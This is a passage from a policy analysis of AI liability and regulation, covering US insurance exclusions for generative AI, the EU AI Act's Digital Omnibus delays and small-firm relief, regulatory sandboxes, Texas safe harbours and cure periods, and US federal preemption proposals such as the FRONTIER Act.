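That is changing in the United States. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has written optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", the part of a policy that normally covers libel. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes a narrower version that removes only this last part. An insurer that adopts the narrower version would still pay if a chatbot's bad advice injured a customer, but not if the chatbot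 called the customer a fraudster.

Insurers had filed 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were in force, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. The count comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance and so stands to gain when customers are worried. It covers filings, which let an insurer use an exclusion, rather than policies that contain one. Jergler's sources did not expect to know how widely insurers would use the exclusions until customers renewed their policies.

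The exclusions apply to any claim arising out of generative AI, so a builder who used a chatbot for one estimate might lose cover for a later accident on the same job. Rosanes also reports that no state-licensed insurer offered a policy to fill the gap, whereas businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO began excluding cyber losses. Some British insurers, by contrast, now state expressly that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. The exclusions should matter less for hiring tools, because employers usually insure against discrimination claims under a separate type of policy.

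Insurers have good reason to be cautious. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera that passes an entire run of defective products, so that one mistake produces thousands of identical claims. Insurers normally rely on only a few customers having a bad year at the same time, and that fails if many customers use the same faulty model. They also have few past losses on which to base prices.

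Losing this cover may give a large developer a stronger reason to avoid mistakes, since it will pay for them itself. But if a small firm loses its cover, the problem of damages that nobody can pay returns.

### When liability deters too much

Companies cannot plan for a risk that neither their lawyers nor their insurers can price. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets hopes to earn $500,000 from a medical chatbot. If a rule required $300,000 of tests, the start-up would still expect to earn $200,000, so it would launch. Under liability alone it could skip the tests, but its lawyers estimate the chance of a $5 million judgment at anything from 1% to 10%. Because the start-up can lose only its $2 million, the expected cost of a judgment is $20,000 to $200,000, which is less than the cost of the tests. Cautious founders may still drop a useful product rather than accept a one-in-ten chance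 of losing everything. Bolder founders may launch it untested, and a user awarded $5 million for a serious injury would then recover at most $2 million.

Uncertain liability can therefore deter good products and fail to deter bad ones. Patents for medical implants fell after a threat of wider lawsuits, which suggests that liability can deter many good products, though this evidence comes from another industry.

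Uncertainty can also be an argument for new liability laws. When the European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of it, complained that the Commission had chosen "legal uncertainty", according to the law firm Wiggin. Without a common rule, an AI company selling across the EU faces up to 27 national laws on fault and proof. A statute can settle in advance who pays and what a claimant must prove, even if it makes companies liable more often. Courts settle these questions more slowly. Mark Walters waited almost two years for the Georgia ruling on ChatGPT, and it binds no other court.

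## How do rules try to protect people without blocking useful products?

A law that makes a small employer spend $150,000 on an audit to prevent $50,000 of harm wastes $100,000. Lawmakers cannot study every product before they write a rule, so they include general provisions to spare companies pointless work. They limit duties to risky uses, ask less of small firms, postpone start dates, supervise trials, protect companies that follow a recognised standard, allow time to correct violations, or set a date to reconsider the law. All of these lower somebody's costs, but they reduce waste rather than protection only if the work they spare would have cost more than the harm it prevented.

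The European Union uses most of these devices, and in July 2026 it changed several of them at once.

### Limiting duties to risky uses

The AI Act bases most duties on a system's intended purpose. The dates below include the July 2026 changes, which the law firm Cooley summarises.

| Category | Example | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Social scoring | Nobody may sell or use the system | February 2025 |
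| High-risk, stand-alone | Ranking job applicants | Risk management, data checks, human oversight, accuracy, records | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk, built into products | AI in a medical device | The same | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Systems that people could mistake for a person or for reality | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure and labelling | 2 August 2026 |
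| General-purpose models | The model behind a chatbot | Documentation, and risk assessment for the most capable | August 2025 |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost none | – |

Regulating only a list of high-risk uses saves money for developers whose products fall outside it, probably the great majority. But the rules then don't protect the public from serious harm caused by unlisted uses, such as a general chatbot recommending the wrong dose of a medicine.

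Some of the boundaries are hard to defend. Software that estimates whether a person will repay a loan counts as high-risk, but software that detects financial fraud does not, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Yet a customer wrongly suspected of fraud may be worse off than one refused a loan.

Companies also struggle to tell which category their systems fall into. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 business systems under a draft of the Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be high-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. A developer that cannot classify its system saves little, because it has to pay for legal advice or prepare for duties that may not apply.

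A developer may conclude that a tool on the high-risk list is exempt because it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format. The Commission wanted to stop requiring these developers to register their tools in an EU database. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, refused and shortened the form instead. The developer no longer has to summarise its reasons on the form, though regulators can still ask for its full assessment. Keeping the requirement was sensible because the form takes little effort and reveals which developers claim an exemption, information that New York's audit law does not provide.

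The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also changed the rules for AI built into products. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The abandoned factory camera that distinguished workers from animals would still count, because it determined when a machine should stop. But AI in machinery will now come under the EU's machinery rules. The Commission must add requirements reflecting those of the AI Act to these rules by 2 August 2028.

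The Commission may waive particular AI Act duties for medical devices and several other products where existing law already protects people at least as well. This removes duplicated work without reducing protection, provided the Commission applies the condition strictly. It also partly meets the medical device industry's request for an exemption from the Act.

### Lighter duties for small firms

The AI Act makes some of the high-risk duties easier for small developers to meet, but it does not exempt them. Small and medium-sized firms, which have fewer than 250 employees, may submit simplified technical documentation, and regulators must consider their size when setting fines. The Omnibus also lets most of them set up a simpler quality management system, which previously only the very smallest firms could do. The savings could be large, because CEPS put the cost of a full system at €193,000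 to €330,000 for a company starting from nothing. How much a firm saves will depend on guidelines that the Commission has to write.

The Omnibus also extended the simplified documentation and some other relief to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these are somewhat larger firms with fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A large company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the limit for a small mid-cap is now whichever is lower. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks at most €3 million instead of €15 million. This reduction does not apply to fines for prohibited uses.

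A company's number of employees is a poor measure of how much harm its product can do. A vendor with 60 employees can rank applicants for hundreds of employers, while a manufacturer with 5,000 may use AI only to schedule its own deliveries. Simplifying a small vendor's paperwork reduces waste if the paperwork still shows a regulator how the vendor tested the tool. Excusing the vendor from testing would expose just as many applicants to an untested tool as excusing a large company that sold the same one. The number of people a system affects would be a better threshold, although it would be harder for companies to predict and for regulators to check.

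There is no direct evidence yet on the effects of the AI Act's relief for smaller firms. The French research on firms with almost 50 employees suggests that the new limit of 750 employees will discourage some firms from growing past it. The effect should be weaker, though, because a firm that crosses the limit loses access to simpler forms and a lower maximum fine rather than an exemption.

### Europe's delay

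The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone AI systems and by a year for AI built into products. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied.

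The official reason was that the technical standards were not ready. A standard would specify, for example, which tests and records are enough to show an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. Without one, the developer has to decide for itself how to comply, and the regulator may disagree. Many member states had also missed their August 2025 deadline to choose the authorities that would enforce the Act. Until states chose them, the independent bodies that inspect some high-risk products could not get official approval, as the inspectors' trade association complained in Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*.

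The European Commission first proposed linking the start of the duties to the arrival of standards and other guidance, with December 2027 as the latest possible date. Parliament and the Council made that the fixed date so that the start would be predictable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. Companies can now plan, but the public has lost the chance of an earlier start. If the standards are late again, companies will have good reason to expect another postponement and to put off preparing.

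The trade association CCIA welcomed the delay but asked for "bolder" action. It wanted fewer general-purpose models to fall under the strictest duties, and changes to how far the Act's copyright rules reach outside Europe. The consumer organisation BEUC called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without that person's knowledge. Armangau also quotes a lawyer who expected resistance because the Commission had bypassed its usual impact assessment.

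European anti-discrimination and data protection laws still apply to such a loan, so Norwood's warning needs qualifying. But those laws do not require the developer to test the model for bias in the way the AI Act will.

Whether waiting for standards saves more than it costs depends on the product. The Commission estimated, from a weak survey, that compliance would cost 34% more without them. At that rate, a developer that would spend €300,000 with standards saves €102,000 by waiting for them. Suppose it sells a hiring tool and each wrongful rejection costs the applicant €5,000. The delay is worthwhile only if complying during those 16 months would have prevented 20 or fewer wrongful rejections. For a widely used tool, compliance could easily prevent more than that.

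The delay also covers duties that need no technical standard. An employer can tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system without waiting for engineers to agree on how to measure accuracy. The EU could have started that duty on time and postponed only the technical ones. Delaying duties like this one reduced protection for no good reason.

### The exemption for products already on sale

The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. They come under the duties only if the developer significantly changes their design. The Omnibus clarified that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that sells one copy of a ranking tool in November 2027 can sell the same tool to 500 more employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. A rival that launches a similar tool in January 2028 has to meet all of them.

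The exemption for old products spares companies from rebuilding ones that already work, which can be very expensive. But it has no end date for private customers, so it may reduce protection more than the 16-month delay does. It also gives vendors a reason not to improve old tools. If a vendor discovers that its model underrates older applicants and redesigns it, the new version may have to meet every high-risk duty, while the biased version would have stayed exempt. A legislature could avoid this by giving old products a few extra years before the duties apply to them.

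The Act does roughly that for systems that public authorities use, which must comply by 2 August 2030. If OXREC, the Dutch tool for predicting reoffending, counts as a high-risk AI system, the probation service and the developer must meet that deadline, however old its formula is.

### What the Omnibus kept and added

The Omnibus kept the prohibitions, the duties for general-purpose models and the requirement that chatbots disclose that they are AI. Developers of image and text generators already on sale got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to make their output recognisable to software as AI-generated. The law also softened the duty to train staff. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

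From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and whose developers have not taken reasonable precautions. The Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office powers to inspect and fine companies that build a chatbot or other system on their own general-purpose model. It therefore does more than deregulate, but none of its additions help the job applicants and borrowers whose protection it postponed.

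### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, label generated content, and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

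Under this arrangement, companies and officials can find out which duties are unclear before anyone is fined for a mistake. Conscientious companies start protecting people immediately, though others can ignthe law until the fines start. Even then, fines alone may not persuade them, because $20,000 is far less than many companies would spend on complying. In the EU, where penalties are much larger, a year of duties without fines would have been a reasonable alternative to postponing everything.

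Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, imposes no fines. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and offer guidance. Courts and agencies deal with harm under existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. This approach adds almost no compliance costs for companies. It protects people well where an existing law is strong and the harm is visible, but it does little for a rejected applicant who does not know that software ranked her, because the Act does not require anyone to tell her.

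### Regulatory sandboxes

A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised trial in which a company tests a product with a regulator's guidance and sometimes under relaxed rules. The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority created the first one in 2015 to let start-ups try new financial products on a limited number of customers. A case officer helped each start-up work through the rules.

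*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared the money firms raised before and after joining the sandbox. Firms in the sandbox raised about 15% more than firms outside it, a difference of some $700,000, and their probability of raising any money rose by 50%. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports better survival rates and more patenting.

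The regulator did not choose firms at random. It wanted genuine innovations with well-developed plans for testing, and investors might have favoured such firms anyway. To address this, Cornelli and colleagues compared firms that had already joined with firms that the regulator accepted later, so both groups had passed the same selection. They also matched members with outsiders that were similar in age, industry and location and had chief executives of the same sex. Both methods gave an increase of about 15%. The comparison with later members is more convincing, because firms matched on age and location may still differ in the quality of their ideas. But the regulator or the firms may have had reasons for the order in which firms joined.

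Most of the extra money arrived within six months of joining, which suggests that investors treated admission as a stamp of approval. Chief executives with a background in financial law benefited less, presumably because they needed a case officer less. The guidance therefore seems to have removed some real waste.

A stamp of approval may also just move money from firms outside the sandbox to firms inside it. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found evidence of benefits beyond the participants, which suggests the gain was not only a transfer. But Cornelli and colleagues could not assess the effect on consumers, so their study does not show whether the products were safer.

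AI sandboxes have produced guidance but no comparable figures. Spain ran the EU's first AI sandbox, which ended in June 2026. It received 44 applications, and 11 systems completed it, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). Participants learned about the AI Act's high-risk duties, adapted their systems and checked that they complied. The ministry presents this as proof that companies can innovate under regulation, but gives no figures on funding, costs or time to market. The guides that came out of the sandbox may be its most useful result. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI regulator, lists two introductory guides, thirteen on technical requirements, and a set of checklists. Any company can use them, including the 33 applicants whose systems did not complete the programme, and they partly make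 up for the missing standards.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox for medical AI called AI Airlock. It accepted four of 36 applicants for its pilot, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026), and seven of 51 for its second phase. The second phase tested products in workshops or on past or artificial patient data, without affecting anyone's care. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) warns that people may check a device's output less carefully once they get used to it being right, so a human check that works at launch may not work a year later. The agency also found that products built on language models can drift into tasks beyond their approved purpose. Such findings can also help protect patients who use products from companies that never took part.

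An outside evaluation of AI Airlock found that participants were satisfied but wanted the regulator to turn its findings into clear guidance. The evaluation used surveys, interviews and observation, which cannot show whether products reached patients sooner or harmed fewer of them.

Sandboxes also cannot give every developer an answer when a regulator can supervise only seven or eleven products at a time. The AI Act requires each member state to set up or share a sandbox, but *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that in August 2025 only Spain had one running and 16 countries had announced no plans. The Omnibus moved the deadline for setting them up from August 2026 to August 2027. Marcelin also warns that developers may choose the country with the least strict supervision.

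How much protection people lose in a sandbox depends on which rules it relaxes. In the EU, a participant that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith does not risk a fine, but it remains liable for any harm to other people. This is sensible because participants aren't punished for an honest misunderstanding, while anyone they harm can still seek compensation.

Texas goes further by allowing companies to test AI without licences that state law would normally require. Mondaq's *Texas Enacts Sweeping AI Law* states that the attorney general may not pursue participants for violations during the test. However, the AI law's core prohibitions still apply, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*.

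### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* protects a company from penalties if it followed specified steps. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, contains one for companies that develop or use AI in the state. The law prohibits, among other things, developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation.

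Law firms disagree about what a company has to do to qualify for the defence. Baker Botts lists substantial compliance with NIST's risk-management framework as a defence in its own right. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, reads the law more narrowly, as protecting a company from liability for a violation it discovers itself, for example through testing or an internal review under a recognised framework. The wording that DLA Piper (2025) quotes supports the narrower reading, because the reference to NIST leads into "an internal review process", which makes sense only as a way to discover a violation.

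NIST's framework describes how to manage risks but sets no limit on error rates or gaps between groups, so a company could follow it and still sell a biased tool. If following it were enough for protection under Texas law, the state would be rewarding paperwork. The narrower reading requires the company to find the problem, which is more useful to the people affected.

The Texas safe harbour may do little about bias, because the state's ban covers only intentional discrimination. If a lender finds through testing that its software unintentionally rejects too many Black applicants, it has not broken this law and does not need the safe harbour. If the lender meant to reject them, having found the effect in a test would be a weak defence. The safe harbour would matter mainly in unusual cases, such as when a lender discovers through testing that an employee has rigged the software.

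A safe harbour would be more valuable under a law that also covers disparate impact, because employers would have more reason to fear what their own tests will reveal. A legislature could waive penalties for employers that test, report what they find and promptly fix any problems, while letting applicants already harmed claim compensation. This would encourage more testing, as long as the conditions were specific enough for employers to know when they had met them.

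### Time to correct a violation

Texas also gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can seek a penalty. The company has to report the correction, document it and change its internal policies to prevent further violations. Giovanni Capriglione, the state representative who wrote the bill, said "as long as they fix the problem, they'll avoid penalties", according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Colorado's new act usually allows 60 days as well.

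Giving companies time to correct violations works well for honest mistakes that they can undo. If an employer's notice omits the name of the tool, a letter from the attorney general fixes the problem more cheaply than a lawsuit would. Privacy law offers some evidence. In July 2021 California's attorney general reported that 75% of the companies he had notified of violations had corrected them within the 30 days the law then allowed. The others were still within the 30 days or under investigation. But that figure covers only companies that received a notice, and doesn't measure how many others were waiting for one before complying.

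An employer can save money by waiting to comply until it is caught. Suppose it would spend $20,000 a year on notices and records, and there is a 10% chance each year that the attorney general will discover that it has done nothing. If it would then owe $300,000 in penalties, it expects to lose $30,000 a year by ignoring the law, so it complies. If it can avoid all penalties by correcting the violation, ignoring the law costs it nothing until the attorney general notifies it. In Colorado, that notice may never come, because the attorney general has the equivalent of less than half an extra employee for this work.

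A correction also cannot always undo the harm. An employer can fix its hiring software within 60 days, but the job has already gone to someone else. A right to correct therefore suits missing notices and incomplete records better than discriminatory decisions. Lawmakers could limit the right to a company's first violation, or to the first years of a law, when misunderstandings are most common. Colorado's general privacy law took the second approach and ended its right to correct in January 2025, but the Texas right has no end date.

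### Review and expiry dates

A review date requires officials to reconsider a law, while an expiry date ends the law unless the legislature renews it. Both address the worry that early rules are based on the products that existed when they were written.

Utah's 2024 AI law, which required some businesses to tell customers that they were dealing with AI, was set to expire in May 2025. That year, legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed it, so that most businesses have to disclose that they use AI only if a customer clearly asks. The deadline gave legislators an occasion to revise the law, but they might have done so anyway. Colorado replaced its own 2024 AI act even though that act had no expiry date.

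Expiry dates can also create waste. An employer that expects a law to end in two years has little reason to pay for a testing system that would last ten, and may do the minimum until it knows whether the legislature will renew the law. Even if the law works, its supporters have to win the same vote again. And if the legislature is too busy or divided to act, people lose the law's protection even though no one decided to end it.

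The AI Act relies on reviews instead. The Commission must consider each year whether the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses need changing. A review is less disruptive than an expiry date, but officials can carry it out and change nothing. It also depends on evidence, and the Commission will have to wait longer for evidence of how the high-risk duties work because the EU has postponed them. Lawmakers could make reviews more useful by requiring companies and regulators to record compliance costs, corrections and harms from the first day.

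### The devices compared

| Device | Whose costs it lowers | Protection it gives up | Evidence | Waste or protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties only for risky uses | Developers of everything else | Against serious harm from unlisted uses | 40% of systems in one exercise were hard to classify | Reduces waste if the categories are clear |
| Lighter duties for small firms | Small and some mid-sized firms | Little if only forms are simpler; more if testing is optional | None yet for AI; French firms avoided growing past a size limit | Simpler forms reduce waste; exemptions reduce protection |
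| Delayed start | Companies that would have to comply without standards | Whatever the duties would have prevented meanwhile, and for longer if old products stay exempt | Only a small survey on costs | Mixed: the EU also delayed duties that needed no standards |
| Sandboxes | The few firms admitted, and others if the regulator publishes guidance | Depends on which rules it relaxes | About 15% more funding in British finance; no outcome figures for AI | Reduces waste, on a small scale |
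| Safe harbours | Companies that follow the stated steps | Penalties for harm that occurs despite those steps | None yet from Texas | Reduces waste if it rewards finding and fixing problems |
| Time to correct | Companies that make mistakes, and those that wait to be caught | The incentive to comply before a letter arrives | Most notified companies in California complied | Reduces waste for paperwork; reduces protection for lasting harm |
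| Review dates | Companies under outdated rules, if officials act | None, unless officials weaken a rule that works | Too little experience so far | Can reduce waste if officials collect evidence |
| Expiry dates | Companies, if the law lapses or the legislature narrows it | All of it, if the law lapses by default | Utah narrowed its law when extending it | Can reduce either |

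## Should one national rule replace state AI laws?

A vendor that sells hiring software across the United States faces rules that vary by state and city. Its customers in New York City need an independent bias audit, those in Colorado will soon owe applicants notices and explanations, and those in California may need test results to defend themselves in court. Congress could replace such rules with a single national one through *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law.

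Congress could require employers to test hiring software for bias once a year. States could require more if that rule were a federal minimum (a "floor"), but not if it were a maximum (a "ceiling"). Congress could also suspend the states' rules without writing one of its own.

| What Congress enacts | Tests a year in a state with no rule | Tests a year in a state that requires four |
|---|---|---|
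| A minimum of one test | 1 | 4 |
| A maximum of one test | 1 | 1 |
| A suspension of state rules and no federal rule | 0 | 0 |

A national minimum helps applicants in the state with weaker rules and preserves protections in the stricter state, but employers still face two sets of rules. A national maximum spares employers that trouble by reducing protections for applicants in the stricter state.

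### What differing laws cost, and what they offer

If 20 states each required a bias report in a different format, and each report cost a vendor $40,000 to prepare, the vendor would spend $800,000. If all 20 accepted the same report, it would spend $40,000. The extra cost comes from differences between the laws, which a count of laws does not measure. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Among the best-known state laws, New York's and Illinois's transparency rules for the most advanced models are substantially identical to California's, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). State rules on AI in hiring vary much more.

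CCIA also estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Its chief economist expects $561 billion of that, or 94%, to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws barely slow adoption, preemption would produce almost none of this gain.

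A better argument for uniformity is that one state's legislators can end up setting rules for the whole country. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so it may follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. If that state is California, about eight in nine Americans would live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. The argument is strong for rules on how developers train a model, which happens once for the whole market, but weak for rules on use, because an employer can send the notices Colorado requires to Colorado applicants alone.

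The main argument for state authority is that Congress has passed no AI statute on biased hiring or false statements, while states have acted. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls state lawmakers a "backstop" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States can also learn from each other's mistakes. Before Colorado's regulators drafted their presumption about when a tool influences a decision, they could see how few New York City employers had published audits.

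Lawmakers learn little from such experiments if a state repeals its law before it takes effect, as Colorado did, or cannot afford to enforce it. Bullock argues that states lack the capacity for complicated programmes. Illinois will require developers of the most advanced models to hire outside auditors, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for the auditors. Because developers pay the auditors, the auditors may compete to be the least demanding. These problems are a good reason to build a federal programme, but they do less to justify stopping a state from adding to one.

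### The Senate vote of 2025

In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. According to Bullock, it would have preempted every state AI law that was not "generally applicable" and replaced them with essentially nothing. Generally applicable laws, such as the law against fraud, bind people whether or not they use AI.

The moratorium would therefore have blocked Colorado's first AI act and New York City's audits. Rejected applicants would have kept their rights under ordinary discrimination law, but nobody would have had to tell them that software had ranked them. The moratorium would not have blocked defamation claims like the one Mark Walters brought against OpenAI, because defamation law applies to every speaker. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

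### The executive order

President Trump tried another route on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. That takes the Constitution, an act of Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it. The order instead told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and states that had them would lose some federal broadband money.
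- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
- The FTC was to issue its statement on state laws and truthful outputs.

Only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). By 22 June the Commerce Department had not published its list, which the communications regulator needed before it could start.

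The order also called for a proposal to Congress that would not preempt state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions do not mention private employers' hiring tools or false statements. They apply only to the proposal, so the task force could still sue over a state law in one of these areas.

State rules on biased hiring were an obvious target, since the order criticised Colorado's act by name. Jung counts the act's suspension as the task force's first win, but Colorado agreed to the pause, and no judge decided whether the act was constitutional. Other states may fight instead. One of the task force's theories is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, which the Supreme Court made harder to argue in 2023. The Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the pork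 came from other states, and refused to treat effects in other states as enough to invalidate a law.

The task force has little basis for challenging a state-law claim over a false AI statement. Georgia's defamation law, for example, is not an AI law and existed long before chatbots.

### The White House framework and its rivals

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations asking Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, welcomed the framework but warned that an overly restrictive approach might "invite legal challenge".

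Under such a standard, whether a hiring rule survived would depend on which burdens Congress considered undue. A law that makes an employer post a notice costs little, while a yearly audit costs more and may catch more bias. Under a test based only on burden, the notice requirement would survive and the audit requirement would not, even if the audit did more good. Defamation suits are a less natural target than statutes written for AI, though a developer facing many suits might well call them a burden.

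Senators have proposed other approaches. A draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would preempt state laws that conflict with it. Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, would give a federal AI centre a permanent legal basis and have it help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung argues that this would let agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and displace state law by implication. Courts usually infer an intention to displace state law when federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state rules. Jung's argument seems doubtful because voluntary practices leave states a lot of room to make their own rules.

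### The draft of June 2026

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act, the first serious bipartisan attempt at a national rule. It combined new federal duties for the largest developers with a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". "Development" meant what a developer does before deployment, such as training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The freeze did not cover generally applicable laws or rules on what happens after deployment, including the distribution, offering and use of an AI product.

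Most of Colorado's new act would have survived the freeze, because the notice, explanation and human review owed to the rejected bookkeeper in Denver all concern an employer's use of a tool. Defamation claims would also have survived, as general law. But if a state had required vendors to test their models for bias before release, the freeze would probably have blocked that requirement for three years, and the draft's duties on catastrophic risk would not have replaced it.

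Colorado also requires vendors to tell employers what kinds of data they used to train a tool, and the draft's effect on that duty is less certain. The duty applies when a vendor supplies the tool, so a court could treat it as a rule on distribution. But Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, Roll Call reported. A vendor would have cited that example to argue that the draft preempted Colorado's requirement too.

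Carson objected that the draft turned the present floor into a "federal ceiling" and would stop states from addressing new harms. That was a fair description of the three years as they applied to model development, but it was mostly wrong about hiring decisions and false statements, because the draft let states regulate use and apply their general laws. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* likewise concluded that the draft largely preserved state authority over deployment and consumer uses.

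Bullock doubted that courts would apply the freeze only to the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models. No existing preemption statute uses the freeze's phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have had no precedent to follow. The sponsors' own example, the California law on training data, supports this doubt because it is not one of those three laws. If the freeze had reached only those three, Congress would have replaced state duties with similar federal ones, which Bullock considered a very reasonable compromise.

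### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July. It would set federal duties for developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The larger developers in this group would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, submit to outside audits and report serious incidents.

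In return, section 9 would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the clause is aimed at laws such as the three that California, New York and Illinois have already passed, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

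The bill creates no federal rule on biased or false outputs, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the harms they cause. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected a million applicants would not meet this definition, because nobody would have died and no property would have been lost. A chatbot that recommended dangerous doses to 60 parents in separate conversations would not meet it either.

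The bill would also leave state law on false and biased outputs nearly intact. Section 9 expressly exempts general laws, including defamation law, and state regulation of deployers through civil-rights and consumer law. New York City's bias audit should survive because, although it is an outside audit, it does not concern catastrophic risk. Even a state order that vendors test hiring models for bias should survive. The exemption for rules on deployers would not protect that order, but the order falls outside the three areas in which the bill restricts states.

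Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said of the June draft that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The July bill nearly does this but has two gaps. The first is that the federal duties start at 10²⁶ operations, while section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds a model. A state therefore could not make a smaller developer disclose its tests for catastrophic risk, even though no federal duty would apply to that developer.

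The second gap could affect false outputs. The clause on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Most of its examples are grave, such as the theft of a model or loss of control over it, but the wording does not limit the clause to catastrophes. If a state required developers to report chatbots' medical advice that had injured adults, a developer could argue that each injury was a safety incident and that only Congress may require the report. A rule about injuries to children would be safe, because the bill exempts laws that protect minors. The clause's heading and the sponsors' summary both support a narrower reading, and a few extra words in the bill would settle the matter.

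### The November revision and the next Congress

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. Depending on its wording, the change may let states cover the smaller developers that the July bill would leave unregulated. It makes little difference to rules on hiring and claims over false statements, because section 9 hardly affected them before the revision.

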